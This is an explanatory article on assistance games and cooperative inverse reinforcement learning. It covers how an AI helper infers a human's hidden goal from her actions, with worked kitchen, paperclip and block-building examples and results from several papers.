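# Cooperative planning between a human and an AI agent when only the human knows the goal

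## What it means to plan for a goal only one partner knows

In cooperative planning with a one-sided goal, a person and an AI agent work on the same task and succeed or fail together, but only the person knows what counts as success. The agent has to infer the goal from what the person does, says and corrects, and it often has to act before it is sure. Researchers in artificial intelligence and robotics have studied this problem under several names, including intelligent assistance, value alignment and cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. The last is also the name of the founding game-theoretic model from 2016.

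Cooking is the usual small example. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac, Gates and colleagues, 2017) describes a kitchen where a person wants either soup or salad and the robot helping her does not know which. Both dishes need chopped tomatoes and toasted bread. Soup also needs the tomatoes puréed, while salad needs spinach, which does not go in the soup. The robot can therefore start slicing bread without knowing the dish, but if it purées the tomatoes, it risks using ones she wanted for a salad.

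If the cook announces "soup" at the start, her helper has an ordinary planning problem of finding the steps that lead to soup. If the helper instead watches her cook the dish once and later cooks alone, it learns the goal before acting on it. Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from observed behaviour, is the standard method for learning the goal in this case. But often the two cook together, and the helper has to act while it is still learning what the cook wants. Her actions then both advance the meal and give the helper evidence about which dish she is making.

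### The parts of an assistance game

An assistance game is a formal model of acting while still learning the goal. Its two players, the human and the assistant, share a reward function whose parameters only the human observes. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defined the version that most later work follows.

| Part | Meaning | In the kitchen |
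|---|---|---|
| S | the possible states of the world | what is on the counter, whole, chopped or toasted |
| Aᴴ and Aᴿ | the actions open to the human and to the assistant | both can chop, slice or wait; only the assistant can purée and toast |
| T | the probability of each next state, given the present state and both actions | slicing turns a loaf into slices |
| Θ | the set of possible goals θ | soup, salad |
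| R | the shared reward, which depends on the state, both actions and θ | 1 for the right dish, otherwise 0 |
| P₀ | the prior, a distribution over starting states and goals | an empty counter, with soup and salad equally likely |
| γ | a discount factor from 0 to 1; below 1, later rewards count for less | dinner soon is better than dinner late |

Play begins with a random draw of a starting state and a goal θ from the prior P₀. Only the human sees θ, but both players know the prior and see the state of the world and each other's actions. The order of moves varies from paper to paper. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues let the two act at the same time. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) lets the human go first, so that the assistant can respond to her action within the same step.

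*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) allows the goal θ to be any information that encodes the shared task, not just a dish, and gives the example of a set of tests that a program should pass. θ can also include constraints. Neither player gets a bonus for teaching or learning, and these activities are worthwhile only because they raise the shared reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues consider this a key property of the game.

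A policy is a rule for choosing actions from what a player has seen. The assistant's policy can use the whole history of states and actions but not θ; the human's can use θ as well. A pair of policies earns the expected return

J(πᴴ, πᴿ) = E( Σₜ γᵗ · R(sₜ, aₜᴴ, aₜᴿ; θ) ),

where the average runs over starting states, goals and everything that chance does afterwards.

Most authors consider the game solved when they have found a pair of policies that maximises J. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues add that such a pair is the best the two could do if they coordinated perfectly before the human learned her goal. A real assistant has made no such agreement with the people it meets. Fisac and colleagues illustrate the problem with a person who can press a blue or a red button to ask for a blue or a red object. The blue button can stand for either object, provided both partners have the same convention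 in mind.

A more modest target is a best response, the policy that does best given a fixed policy for the other partner. In every optimal pair, each policy is a best response to the other, but two policies can be best responses to each other without being an optimal pair. For example, if a helper ignores hints and a cook therefore gives none, neither can do better by changing policy alone, but dinner is worse than it would be if the cook gave hints and the helper used them.

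### From an action to a belief

The assistant's belief is a probability distribution over the possible goals. After each human action, Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

new belief in θ ∝ old belief in θ × probability of the action if θ is the goal.

Suppose soup and salad are equally likely, and the cook reaches for a knife. She would do this with probability 0.6 if she were making salad and 0.2 if she were making soup. Multiplying each probability by the prior of 0.5 gives 0.30 for salad and 0.10 for soup. Dividing 0.30 by the sum of 0.40 gives a probability of 0.75 that she is making salad.

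Suppose the helper can fetch lettuce, which is worth +1 if the dish is salad and −2 if it is soup. Waiting is worth 0. Before the knife appears, fetching has an expected value of 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 2 = −0.5, so the helper should wait. Afterwards, the expected value is 0.75 × 1 − 0.25 × 2 = +0.25, so the helper should fetch the lettuce. Fetching is better than waiting when the helper's probability that the dish is salad is above two thirds.

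In the same example, the knife appears with probability 0.4, and the helper then gains 0.25 on average. If the cook does something else, the helper's belief in salad drops to a third and the helper keeps waiting. The value of information from seeing her first move before deciding is therefore 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.1. Knowing the dish outright would be worth 0.5, so no question to the cook could be worth more than that.

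The probabilities 0.6 and 0.2 have to come from somewhere, namely from the human model, the assistant's assumption about how a person with a given goal behaves. By far the most common choice is Boltzmann rationality:

P(a | s, θ) = exp(β · Q(s, a; θ)) / Σ exp(β · Q(s, a′; θ)),

with the sum running over all actions a′ open to her. Q is the total reward she can expect after taking action a in state s when her goal is θ. Better actions are exponentially more likely, and β sets how strongly. At β = 0 she picks at random, and the assistant learns nothing from watching her. As β grows without limit she picks only the best action, or picks evenly among several equally good ones. Fisac and colleagues trace the rule to the Luce choice rule, a long-standing model of decisions in psychology and econometrics. The noise has a practical use as well. If the assistant assumed a flawless cook, a single slip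 could drive its belief in the true dish to zero, and no later evidence could bring it back.

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020), a paper on learning rewards from people, extends the idea beyond physical actions. It treats each kind of human behaviour as a choice from an explicit or implicit set of options, so the choice is evidence about the reward.

How much the assistant learns from the same action depends heavily on β. Suppose the cook has only two options, the knife and the soup pot. The probabilities above then mean that she prefers the knife by 1.5 to 1 for salad and the pot by 4 to 1 for soup. Doubling β squares both ratios, and seeing her choose the knife then raises the assistant's belief in salad to 0.92. Halving β takes the square root of both ratios, and the same choice raises the belief to only 0.62, which is below two thirds, so the assistant should leave the lettuce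 where it is.

### Why a fixed human policy gives a POMDP

Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe a simplified cook who looks only at her recipe and the food prepared so far, not at what the robot has done or will do. The robot can treat her as part of the environment, which leaves it as the only decision-maker. Its task is then a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a planning problem in which part of the state is hidden from the planner. Here the hidden part is the cook's goal, and her actions are observations that provide evidence about it. Solving this POMDP gives the robot's best response to that particular cook.

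The reduction works only if the human's policy is fixed. If she plans around changes in the robot's belief, the environment changes with what the robot intends to do, and Malik and colleagues point out that the problem is then no longer an ordinary POMDP.

POMDPs are hard to solve because a plan must specify what the robot does after every sequence of observations it might make. In one example plan from Malik and colleagues, the robot starts by preparing meat. If the human then prepares bread, the robot prepares more bread; if she prepares tomatoes, it prepares more tomatoes; if she prepares meat too, it does nothing. This plan covers only two turns. With three actions on each side and five turns, a plan must specify an action for each of 121 possible situations, so there are 3¹²¹ plans, more than 10⁵⁷. Some algorithms avoid listing them all, but finite-horizon POMDP planning is still PSPACE-complete,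 which means that in the worst case it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a moderate (polynomial) amount of memory. Nobody has a fast general algorithm for such problems, and finding one would settle the P versus NP question.

### Fern and colleagues' hidden-goal model

Work on assistance as a POMDP is older than the assistance game. Fern and colleagues proposed an "assistant POMDP" in a 2007 conference paper, and Fern and Tadepalli introduced the name "hidden-goal MDP" in *A Computational Decision Theory for Interactive Assistants* (2010). (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the fully observable counterpart of a POMDP.) The fullest account is the journal version, *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2014).

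In their model, a person picks a goal from a finite list and works towards it, taking turns with an assistant, which may choose to do nothing on its turn. The assistant knows the list in advance and sees the world and the person's actions. The person follows a fixed policy that depends only on the current state and her goal. The policy need not be optimal, and it ignores the assistant's beliefs. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues later called this the main difference from their own game, because a person modelled as part of the environment has no incentive to teach the assistant.

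Even this restricted problem is PSPACE-complete, and it remains so when the world itself contains no randomness. The proof relies on a person whose actions reveal almost nothing about her goal until it is too late to help. Fern and colleagues called such cases pathological and assumed that real people reveal their goals early.

Their assistant therefore used a shortcut. It updated its belief by Bayes' rule, then scored each of its actions a by

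Σ P(g | observations) · Q(s, a; g), summed over the goals g,

where Q is the value of the action if g were the known goal. The lettuce calculation above is this rule in miniature. The rule behaves as if all doubt about the goal will vanish after one step, so it gives no credit to an action whose only use is to gather information. When the belief is spread out it often prefers to do nothing. For the human model, Fern and colleagues began with a Boltzmann policy and corrected it as they recorded a given user's habits.

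They also proved a guarantee for an easier setting, in which the person accepts an offer of help if it suits her goal and otherwise ignores it without penalty. The assistant considers the goals still consistent with her behaviour and offers the help that suits the largest share of them, weighted by prior probability. Each refusal removes at least half of the remaining probability. With 1,000 equally likely goals, the assistant makes at most nine wrong offers.

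Twelve computer science graduate students tried the assistant in two computer games. In the first, the player crossed a grid of 49 rooms to fetch wood, food or gold while the assistant opened doors. The assistant saved 51 to 55 percent of the player's actions, depending on the variant. Opening doors at random would have saved 25 percent, and an assistant that knew the goal would have saved 78 percent. In the second game, which had eight recipes, the savings were about 54 and 64 percent. The baseline in both games was the fewest actions needed to reach the goal without help, a demanding comparison because real people take detours.

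The third test used a simulated user and records of 810 requests to open or save a file among 226 folders. The assistant suggested folders and revised its suggestions as the user clicked. Requests took an average of 1.23 clicks with the assistant, compared with 1.37 with the existing prediction tool and 2.6 with the Windows default. Looking further ahead helped a little in the door game but took many times as much computation, and it made no significant difference in the kitchen.

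These are good results for such a simple rule, but the domains made it easier to do well. Opening the wrong door or suggesting a useless folder does no harm. In the kitchen, where mistakes could matter, Fern and colleagues barred the assistant from pouring ingredients because pouring is irreversible. This excluded the kind of action that is most dangerous when the assistant is uncertain about the goal.

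### Three difficulties that recur

People respond to their assistants. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac stress that the assistant's belief after an action depends on the human's entire policy, because what an action means depends on what she would have done with a different goal. In the kitchen scenario of Fisac and colleagues, the cook at one point waits. A cook who wanted salad and knew that the robot was unsure would have added spinach, so a robot that expects her to send signals can conclude that she wants soup. A robot that expects her to ignore it can't draw that conclusion. But once she takes its belief into account, it has to consider her estimate of that belief, and so on without an obvious end. In the door game, some of the twelve students kept to a fixed path whatever the assistant did, while others were more flexible, so a fixed human policy was a fair description of only part of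 the group.

The agent's model of the human may also be wrong in ways that more observation cannot fix. In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2020), the AI researcher Rohin Shah agreed with his host that behaviour alone cannot distinguish a person who pursues one reward function perfectly from a person who pursues its exact opposite as badly as possible. The agent therefore needs an assumption about how people err that comes from outside the data. Boltzmann rationality is one such assumption, but Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019) observe in *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* that it can fail when people are still finding out what they like. For example, a cook who tries three spices in turn may be learning which she prefers, but an agent that assumes Boltzmann rationality would interpret her choices as noisy errors around a settled preference. In *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential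 Decision Problems* (2022), the assistant keeps a belief over the person's biases as well as her reward function. This is more realistic, but the assistant has to infer more from the same few actions.

Finally, the true goal may be missing from the assistant's list. Bayes' rule divides probability only among the listed goals. Suppose the cook is making a stew, but the list contains only salad and soup. If each of her actions fits salad three times better than soup, the assistant's belief in salad will exceed 99 percent after five actions, and the assistant cannot tell from that number that both candidates are wrong. Fern and colleagues left open how an assistant could discover unlisted goals, but noted that designers can often write a list that is incomplete but still useful. *AvE* (2020) takes a different approach for tasks where the candidate goals are too many or too hard to name. Its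 assistant skips the inference and acts to increase the person's control over her surroundings, so that she can reach whatever goal she has. In the kitchen, that might mean clearing the counter and leaving both the knife and the pot within reach.

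## Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the founding model

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues developed the assistance game from a criticism of inverse reinforcement learning, which looks like a direct way to give a robot the right goal. According to *Post-mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper, 7 years later*, a researcher's retrospective, one naive plan for aligning AI was to run inverse reinforcement learning on a huge record of human behaviour, such as the internet, and then train an AI to maximise the resulting reward function.

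Hadfield-Menell and colleagues saw two flaws in this. The first is that if a person's behaviour often shows that she wants coffee in the morning, a robot that adopts her reward function as its own will want coffee too. This flaw is easy to fix. In an assistance game, the robot's objective is always the human's reward, so it learns to bring her coffee.

The other flaw is harder to fix. Inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the person does the task as efficiently as she would alone. But making one cup of coffee efficiently is a poor way to teach someone else to make coffee. A person who wanted the robot to take over would explain the steps, show it where the spare coffee is, and tell it what to do about a pot left too long on the hot plate. The robot might ask what the button with the steam symbol does, or make a few bad cups under her guidance. The standard method excludes all of this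 because it assumes that the person isn't trying to teach and that the robot only watches.

A shared reward gives both partners a reason to do these things. In economics, the related principal–agent problem concerns an employer who must design incentives for an employee with his own desires. The robot in an assistance game has no desires of its own, and the only obstacle is that it does not know θ. Anything it learns about θ can increase the human's reward later, but teaching it usually reduces her reward now. How much she should give up depends on what the robot can do with the information.

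### Paperclips and staples

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues work out this trade-off in a two-move game without discounting, in which a human and an assistant make paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ lies between 0 and 1. The assistant starts with a uniform prior over θ. The human moves first and makes two items: two staples, one of each, or two paperclips. The assistant sees her choice and then makes 90 staples, 50 of each, or 90 paperclips.

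Rewards here are linear in θ, so the expected reward of any choice the assistant makes is that choice's reward at m, the assistant's average estimate of θ. Ninety staples are worth 90(1 − m), 90 paperclips are worth 90m, and 50 of each are worth 50 whatever m is. The assistant should therefore make 50 of each when m is between 4/9 and 5/9, and otherwise make 90 of the item she seems to prefer.

Suppose the human ignores the assistant and maximises the value of her own two items. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call this "demonstration by expert". Two staples are worth 2(1 − θ), two paperclips are worth 2θ, and one of each is worth exactly 1. All three choices tie at θ = 0.5, where the paper assumes that the expert makes one of each. Otherwise, she makes two of whichever item is worth more. An assistant that expects this behaviour will take two staples to mean that θ is below 0.5, with an average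 of 0.25, and will make 90 staples. If it sees one of each, it will conclude that θ is exactly 0.5 and make 50 of each.

A human who knows how the assistant will respond faces these totals:

| She makes | The assistant makes | Total value | Value at θ = 0.49 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 staples | 90 staples | 92(1 − θ) | 46.92 |
| 1 of each | 50 of each | 51 | 51 |
| 2 paperclips | 90 paperclips | 92θ | 45.08 |

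At θ = 0.49 she slightly prefers staples, and an expert would make two of them. If she makes one of each, she loses 0.02 on her own move, but the assistant's output is worth 50 to her instead of 45.9.

Making one of each is her best choice when 51 ≥ 92(1 − θ), which gives θ ≥ 41/92, and 51 ≥ 92θ, which gives θ ≤ 51/92. This means θ must be between about 0.446 and 0.554. *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, Hadfield-Menell's doctoral dissertation (2021), gives the proof with these payoffs.

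The assistant has no reason to change its responses when she behaves this way. After one of each, its average estimate is still 0.5. After two staples, the average falls from 0.25 to about 0.22, and 90 staples is still the right response. The two policies are now best responses to each other, unlike those of the expert and the assistant that expected an expert.

This example proves the paper's third theorem, that in some games, if the assistant plays its best response to an expert demonstrator, the human's best response is to depart from expert demonstration. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning is the best response to an expert, so people who understand how such a system learns have a reason to violate its assumption that they are demonstrating as experts. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues advise designers to expect experienced users to do this.

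The benefit of teaching, which the theorem does not quantify, is very small in this game. Averaged over all values of θ, the expert and the assistant together earn 69 without teaching and about 69.3 with it. Teaching changes the outcome only for people who are nearly indifferent between the two products.

### The navigation experiment

The gain was much larger in a simulated navigation task. A simulated human steered a robot around a grid for the first half of an episode. The robot then started from a random place and acted alone. The reward at each square was a weighted sum of features, each strongest at a particular point on the map and weaker further away. The robot knew where those points were but not the weights, which could be positive or negative. It inferred the weights with maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, a standard algorithm that assumes a noisily optimal demonstrator.

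Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared two ways of demonstrating. The expert collected as much reward as possible. The instructive demonstrator chose the path τ that maximised

φ(τ) · θ − η ‖φ_θ − φ(τ)‖².

Here φ(τ) is the total of each feature along the path, so the first term is the reward the path collects. φ_θ holds the average totals the robot expects from a person whose true weights are θ. The robot infers weights by matching these totals, so a path whose totals are close to φ_θ leads it towards θ. η sets how much reward the demonstrator will give up to teach the weights more clearly. The rule only approximates the human's best response, which would take a lot of computation to find exactly.

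In one example map with two areas of high reward, the expert went straight to the better one and stayed there, so the robot learned little beyond the location of the maximum. The instructive demonstrator visited both areas, and the robot's estimate of the rewards was much more accurate.

The full experiment tested both demonstrators on the same 500 random settings of the weights, with either 3 or 10 features. The main measure was regret, the reward the robot lost by acting on its inferred weights instead of the true ones. Instructive demonstrations cut the average regret from 11.3 to 0.2 with 3 features and from 16.1 to 4.3 with 10. The robot's estimate of the weights improved much less with 10 features, where its distance from the true weights fell only from 15.3 to 13.3. Presumably many of the remaining errors had little effect on where the robot went.

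The robot ran the same algorithm in both conditions, so the whole improvement came from the demonstrations. But a computer generated those demonstrations using the true weights and an exact description of how the robot learned, and few real teachers know their student that well. The experiment shows how much good teaching could help in this task, but not whether people would teach this way.

In a follow-up, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues varied how close to optimal the robot assumed the human to be, which β controls in the Boltzmann model. Teaching worked best at intermediate values. A robot that assumes the human acts randomly learns nothing from a demonstration. If it assumes she acts perfectly, many different sets of weights predict the same path, so she cannot show the robot which set is hers.

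### Planning for both partners at once

Computing the best pair of policies is very hard in general when partners have different private information, because each must keep track of what the other might believe, including what the other believes about them. These problems, called decentralised POMDPs, are NEXP-complete, and general algorithms for them take doubly exponential time.

In an assistance game, the only private information is θ, which represents the human's goal. The human sees everything the assistant sees, so if she knows how it updates its belief, she can work out that belief exactly. The assistant therefore does not have to guess what she thinks it believes, and neither of them has to model further levels of beliefs about beliefs.

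Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use this to turn the game into a POMDP with a single decision-maker. They imagine a coordinator who sees the world and both partners' actions but not θ. On each turn the coordinator gives the assistant an action and gives the human a decision rule, which is a table listing one action for each possible goal. The human then takes the action listed for her own goal. The hidden state of this POMDP is the state of the world together with the goal, so it has |S| × |Θ| possible values. Some optimal pair of policies therefore depends only on the current state, the assistant's belief and, for the human, her goal.

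The difficulty is the number of decision rules. With |Aᴴ| human actions and |Θ| goals, there are |Aᴴ|^|Θ| possible rules, and the coordinator can combine each with any of the assistant's actions. In a kitchen where both partners have four actions and there are two recipes, the coordinator has 4² × 4 = 64 choices per turn. With ten recipes it has more than four million, because each extra recipe multiplies the number by four.

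The coordinator also settles in advance what each action will mean, and real partners may not agree on this. In an example from Hadfield-Menell's dissertation, a robot learns to cross terrain that contains no lava, and later has to choose between a map with lava and one without. The human is equally likely to like lava or to dislike it just as strongly, and can demonstrate any of several equally good routes. If the human picks among them at random, the robot learns nothing about lava and has to guess, and neither partner can improve the result by changing strategy alone. If both partners take one route to mean "lava is good" and another to mean "lava is bad", the robot always chooses correctly. The opposite code works just as well, but if the human uses one code and the robot uses the other, the robot always chooses wrongly.

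"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" (2016) acknowledges that nobody can program a person to follow the coordinator's tables, but suggests that the solutions might still help train people to be better teachers.

### A faster way to solve the game

Malik and colleagues removed the exponential growth in the number of choices with a method that relies on the human knowing both the state of the world and the goal.

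A standard POMDP planner works backwards from the final turn. For each plan the robot might follow, it stores a list of values, one for each combination of world state and goal. The robot has to average over this list using its belief about the goal. Because the human knows the goal, the planner can find the plan's value to her by reading a single entry. It can then calculate which of her actions is best, given how the robot will respond to each, and discard the others, so it no longer has to try every table that assigns her an action for each goal.

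The step that calculates a plan's value from the values of later plans is called a Bellman update. Suppose the robot's plan σ starts with action aᴿ and continues with plan v(aᴴ) after the human does aᴴ. The modified update is

α_σ(s, θ) = R(s; θ) + γ · max Σ T(s, aᴴ, aᴿ, s′) · α_v(aᴴ)(s′, θ),

where the maximum runs over her actions aᴴ and the sum over next states s′. Malik and colleagues prove that the result is still optimal and that each step takes less time and memory by a factor of |Aᴴ| to the power |Θ|. The planner now chooses only among the robot's own actions.

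The human in this version need not be perfectly rational. The planner can replace the maximum over her actions with an average, weighted by how likely she is to choose each one. Any model of her choices works if these probabilities depend on how valuable the actions are to her, such as Boltzmann rationality.

Malik and colleagues tested the update in a cooking game. On each turn, the human and the robot each prepare one unit of an ingredient or do nothing. They earn a reward of 1 if they complete the human's recipe and 0 otherwise. The table shows how long exact planning took with two ingredients and the number of choices per turn, calculated from the formula above.

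| Recipes | Choices per turn, standard update | Time, standard update | Choices per turn, modified update | Time, modified update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 27 | 4.4 s | 3 | 0.07 s |
| 3 | 81 | 395 s | 3 | 0.11 s |
| 4 | 243 | out of memory | 3 | 0.16 s |
| 5 | 729 | out of memory | 3 | 0.22 s |
| 6 | 2,187 | out of memory | 3 | 0.31 s |

With three recipes, the modified planner was about 3,500 times faster than the standard one. Adding ingredients made the problem harder for both planners than adding recipes did, because extra ingredients give both partners more actions. With three ingredients, the standard planner had not finished after two hours, while the modified one took five seconds.

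The update also improved approximate planners, which can handle larger games. Given an hour, one of them found the best possible solution for games with up to seven ingredients, but with the standard update it earned no reward in games with five or more. The largest game Malik and colleagues solved had about 10¹⁰ states, but most of those states describe quantities of food that both partners can see, and the number of possible goals stayed small.

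### What the cooks learned to do

Faster planning let Malik and colleagues examine how the best human-robot pairs behave. In one game, the human wants either a sandwich (two units of bread and one of meat) or a soup (one unit of bread, one of meat and two of tomatoes). The robot starts with meat, which both recipes need.

A cook who ignores the robot might start a sandwich with bread or meat, and a soup with any of the three ingredients, so if she prepares bread, the robot still cannot tell which dish she wants. In the optimal solution, she prepares tomatoes if she wants soup and does nothing if she wants a sandwich. Doing nothing would waste a turn if she were cooking alone, but it doesn't delay the sandwich here, because a sandwich needs three units and two cooks can prepare four in two turns. The robot prepares the meat on the first turn, and they each prepare one unit of bread on the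 second.

Hadfield-Menell describes another solution to the same game, in which the cook signals that she wants a sandwich by preparing bread instead of waiting. The robot reasons that she would have chosen tomatoes if she wanted soup. Either signal lets the pair finish in two turns. In both solutions the cook prepares tomatoes when she wants soup, so a robot could cooperate with either cook by inferring that she wants a sandwich whenever she doesn't prepare tomatoes.

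In games with three ingredients and various numbers of recipes, pairs in which the human taught the AI always completed the right dish, while pairs in which the human acted as if alone failed up to half the time.

Malik and colleagues then tested how well partners who had not planned for each other worked together, using three ingredients and four recipes. They trained robots on four models of the human, who either taught or did not and was either perfectly rational or Boltzmann-rational, and paired each robot with each kind of simulated human. When the human taught, the pairs succeeded 94 percent of the time if she was perfectly rational and 91 percent if she was Boltzmann-rational. When she did not teach, the success rates were 70 and 41 percent.

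The robot's assumption about the human made less difference. Three of the four robots averaged about 76 percent success across all the humans. The fourth, which expected a noisy human who did not teach, averaged 66 percent. It did better than the others with that kind of human, but still succeeded only 48 percent of the time. In this small game, a robot lost little by wrongly expecting to be taught, but success was much less likely when the human did not teach.

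Malik and colleagues also ran what they call a very preliminary pilot with 12 people, ten of whom had a technical background. Each participant worked with two virtual robots, one that expected teaching and one that did not. The games lasted two turns and had two to five recipes. The robot that expected teaching was only marginally more successful overall (p = 0.08). It was clearly better with five recipes but no different with fewer. Ten of the 12 participants preferred the robot that expected teaching.

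The experimenters had told participants which robot was the "student" that expected to be taught and which was the "observer" that would only watch. The pilot is therefore weak evidence about whether people teach without prompting, and the labels may also have influenced the ratings. Participants' own accounts are more suggestive. Many said they had behaved much the same way with both robots, and one explained that she always picked ingredients that would eliminate the wrong recipes as fast as possible.

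### Learning the reward first, or learning while acting

Even if nobody teaches the agent, designers must choose whether it learns a reward function first and then optimises it, or learns while it acts. Shah and colleagues (2020) argued for learning while acting, which they call assistance. The speakers in the Machine Learning Reading Group @ CUED's *Benefits and Shortcomings of Assistance* similarly describe an assistance game as one in which a single policy both infers a person's preferences and acts on them.

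The case for assistance starts by holding the human's policy fixed, which reduces the assistant's problem to a POMDP. Laidlaw and colleagues credit this reduction to Shah and colleagues. In this POMDP, the assistant can choose to learn the reward first, by watching for a few turns, settling on an estimate and then optimising it. Since this is one of the available policies, the best policy must do at least as well with the same human.

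The sandwich-and-soup game shows where the extra reward can come from. Soup takes four units, so two cooks can make it in two turns only if neither misses a turn. If the robot spends the first turn watching, the soup will be late. If it learns while acting, it prepares meat on the first turn, which is useful for either dish, and finds out from the cook's tomatoes which dish she wants just before it needs to know, without having to ask.

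Learning the goal during the task has another advantage. Woodward, Finn and Hausman (2020) point out in *Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist* that designers often collect rewards and demonstrations before training begins, when the human is least sure what information would help the agent. Once the two are working together, the human can see what the agent has misunderstood and respond to it. A designer could get some of this benefit by alternating between letting the agent act and updating its reward function, but such an agent still would not choose actions in order to learn from them.

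The argument assumes that the planner can find the best policy and that its model of the human is right. Both assumptions are easier to meet when the agent learns the reward first. Once it has fixed its estimate of the reward, it only has to plan for a known goal. An assistant must plan for every belief it might come to hold, and it needs a model of how the person will behave while it acts beside her. The modified Bellman update removes the extra computation needed to account for a human who plans around the robot, but the remaining problem is a POMDP, which is still hard to solve. If the planner has to approximate, an assistant can do worse than a simpler system that learned the reward first.

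Laidlaw and colleagues write that researchers had largely dismissed assistance games for complex settings because of these two problems, planning under uncertainty and modelling the human. Most of the earlier games they list had about ten possible goals or fewer, such as collecting lemons or gemstones, and took place in small two-dimensional grids.

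## A block-building task with two possible goals

In some assistance games, a single human action can reveal the whole goal, and the assistant then needs very little planning under uncertainty. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac worked out when this happens and illustrated the result with a game small enough to solve by hand.

A human and an assistant take turns building a shape from four blocks. There are two possible shapes, A and B, and only the human knows which one she wants. She doesn't care where the shape stands or which way it faces, so the assistant can't tell from her first block which shape she wants. Both shapes have a block on top of the first one, and the assistant places that block.

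Each partner now has one block left. Shape A needs both of these blocks at the side of the stack, while shape B needs one at the side and one on top. The human goes first, and the assistant sees where she puts her block. The pair gains 1 point for each correct block and loses 1 for each wrong one.

| Human places | Assistant places | Score if the goal is A | Score if the goal is B |
|---|---|---|---|
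| side | side | 2 | 0 |
| side | top | 0 | 2 |
| top | side | 0 | 2 |
| top | top | −2 | 0 |

If the assistant knew the goal, the pair would always score 2.

### The limit on literal inference

An assistant that interprets actions literally assumes that the human works on the task as she would alone. A human who wants A would then put her block at the side. One who wants B would put it at the side half the time and on top half the time, since both are equally good.

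Let b be the assistant's prior belief that the goal is A. After a side placement, Bayes' rule gives

belief in A = b / (b + (1 − b)/2) = 2b / (1 + b).

If b is 0.2, the belief rises to only 0.33. The assistant then expects to score 0.67 by placing its block at the side and 1.33 by placing it on top, so it chooses the top and completes B. If the human puts her block on top instead, the assistant is certain that she wants B and puts its own block at the side, which also completes B. Whenever b is below one third, a human who wants A cannot get it, whatever she does. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call this assistant incorrigible in the short term, because she cannot correct its mistake before the shape is finished.

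Greater human rationality does not help. In the earlier example of the knife and the soup pot, doubling β squared the odds because the cook preferred a different tool for each dish. Here, a larger β makes a human who wants A more likely to choose the side, but a human who wants B has no preference between the placements, so she still chooses the side half the time. A side placement is therefore at most twice as likely under A as under B, which is not enough to raise a belief of 0.2 in A above one half.

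Lazarski and Fernández Fisac also prove a general version. Suppose k actions are best for goal A when the human works alone, m actions are best for goal B, and all of A's best actions are also among B's. After one of these shared actions, the literal assistant's belief in A cannot exceed mb / (mb + k(1 − b)). If B had ten best actions instead of two, the limit at b = 0.2 would be 0.71, so the assistant would build A but still could not be certain that A was the goal.

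### Four levels of reasoning

The assistant can learn more from a placement by considering what the human would have done with a different goal. People do this routinely with language. *Communication in Action* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a friend who says she ate some of the pizza in the refrigerator. Her statement would be literally true if she had eaten all of it, but the listener concludes that some is left, because otherwise she would have said "all". Linguists call this pragmatic inference, and Ho and colleagues argue that people interpret demonstrations in a similar way.

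Lazarski and Fernández Fisac apply the idea to the blocks by building up four models:

- The human acting alone does what is best for her goal and ignores the assistant.
- The literal assistant expects that human and updates its belief accordingly.
- The teaching human predicts how the literal assistant would respond to each placement and chooses the one that leads to the better joint result.
- The pragmatic assistant expects the teaching human.

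The teaching human imagines a literal assistant that is somewhat noisy. It follows the Boltzmann rule with its own β, so it usually makes the better placement but sometimes makes the worse one. Suppose this β is 1 and b is again 0.2. If she places her block at the side, the literal assistant also chooses the side 34 percent of the time. If she places it on top, the assistant is certain that she wants B, and it makes the mistake of choosing the top only 12 percent of the time. Her expected scores are then:

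| Her goal | If she places at the side | If she places on top |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.68 | −0.24 |
| B | 1.32 | 1.76 |

When the human worked alone, the two placements were equally good for B. Now the top is better for B because it makes the literal assistant certain that she wants B, which leads to fewer mistakes. A perfectly rational teaching human therefore chooses the top for B and the side for A. The pragmatic assistant interprets her choices on this basis, so a side placement raises its belief in A to 1, whatever the prior was. It then adds its own block at the side, and the pair scores 2. They also score 2 when she wants B.

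This argument depends on the noise in the imagined assistant. A literal assistant that always made the better placement would complete B wherever the teaching human put her block. She would score 2 if she wanted B and 0 if she wanted A, so she would have no reason to prefer either placement. With only a little noise, her preference is very weak, and a real person would have to be extremely precise to act on it reliably. At b = 0.2 and with the imagined assistant's β at 1, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's formulas imply that the pragmatic assistant builds A after a side placement only if it assumes the human's β is above about 2.7. If the imagined assistant's β is 5, that threshold rises to about 20. The pragmatic assistant can be certain of the human's goal only if it assumes she is perfectly rational.

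Lazarski and Fernández Fisac compare the resulting code, in which the side means A and the top means B, to a focal point, a solution people settle on because it stands out. The opposite code would not work as well here, because a block on top spoils shape A, whereas in the earlier example of the red and blue buttons either code would have worked equally well.

### When one action is enough

The theorem in Lazarski and Fernández Fisac has two conditions. First, the signals must be disjoint, meaning that no action is a teaching human's best choice for two different goals. Second, after any signal, the pair must still be able to earn as much as if the assistant had known the goal from the start. If both conditions hold, a perfectly rational teaching human and a perfectly rational pragmatic assistant are an optimal pair for the rest of the game. The signal removes all doubt about the goal without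 reducing what the pair can earn, so they earn as much as a fully informed team would. No pair can do better than that, even with further levels of reasoning.

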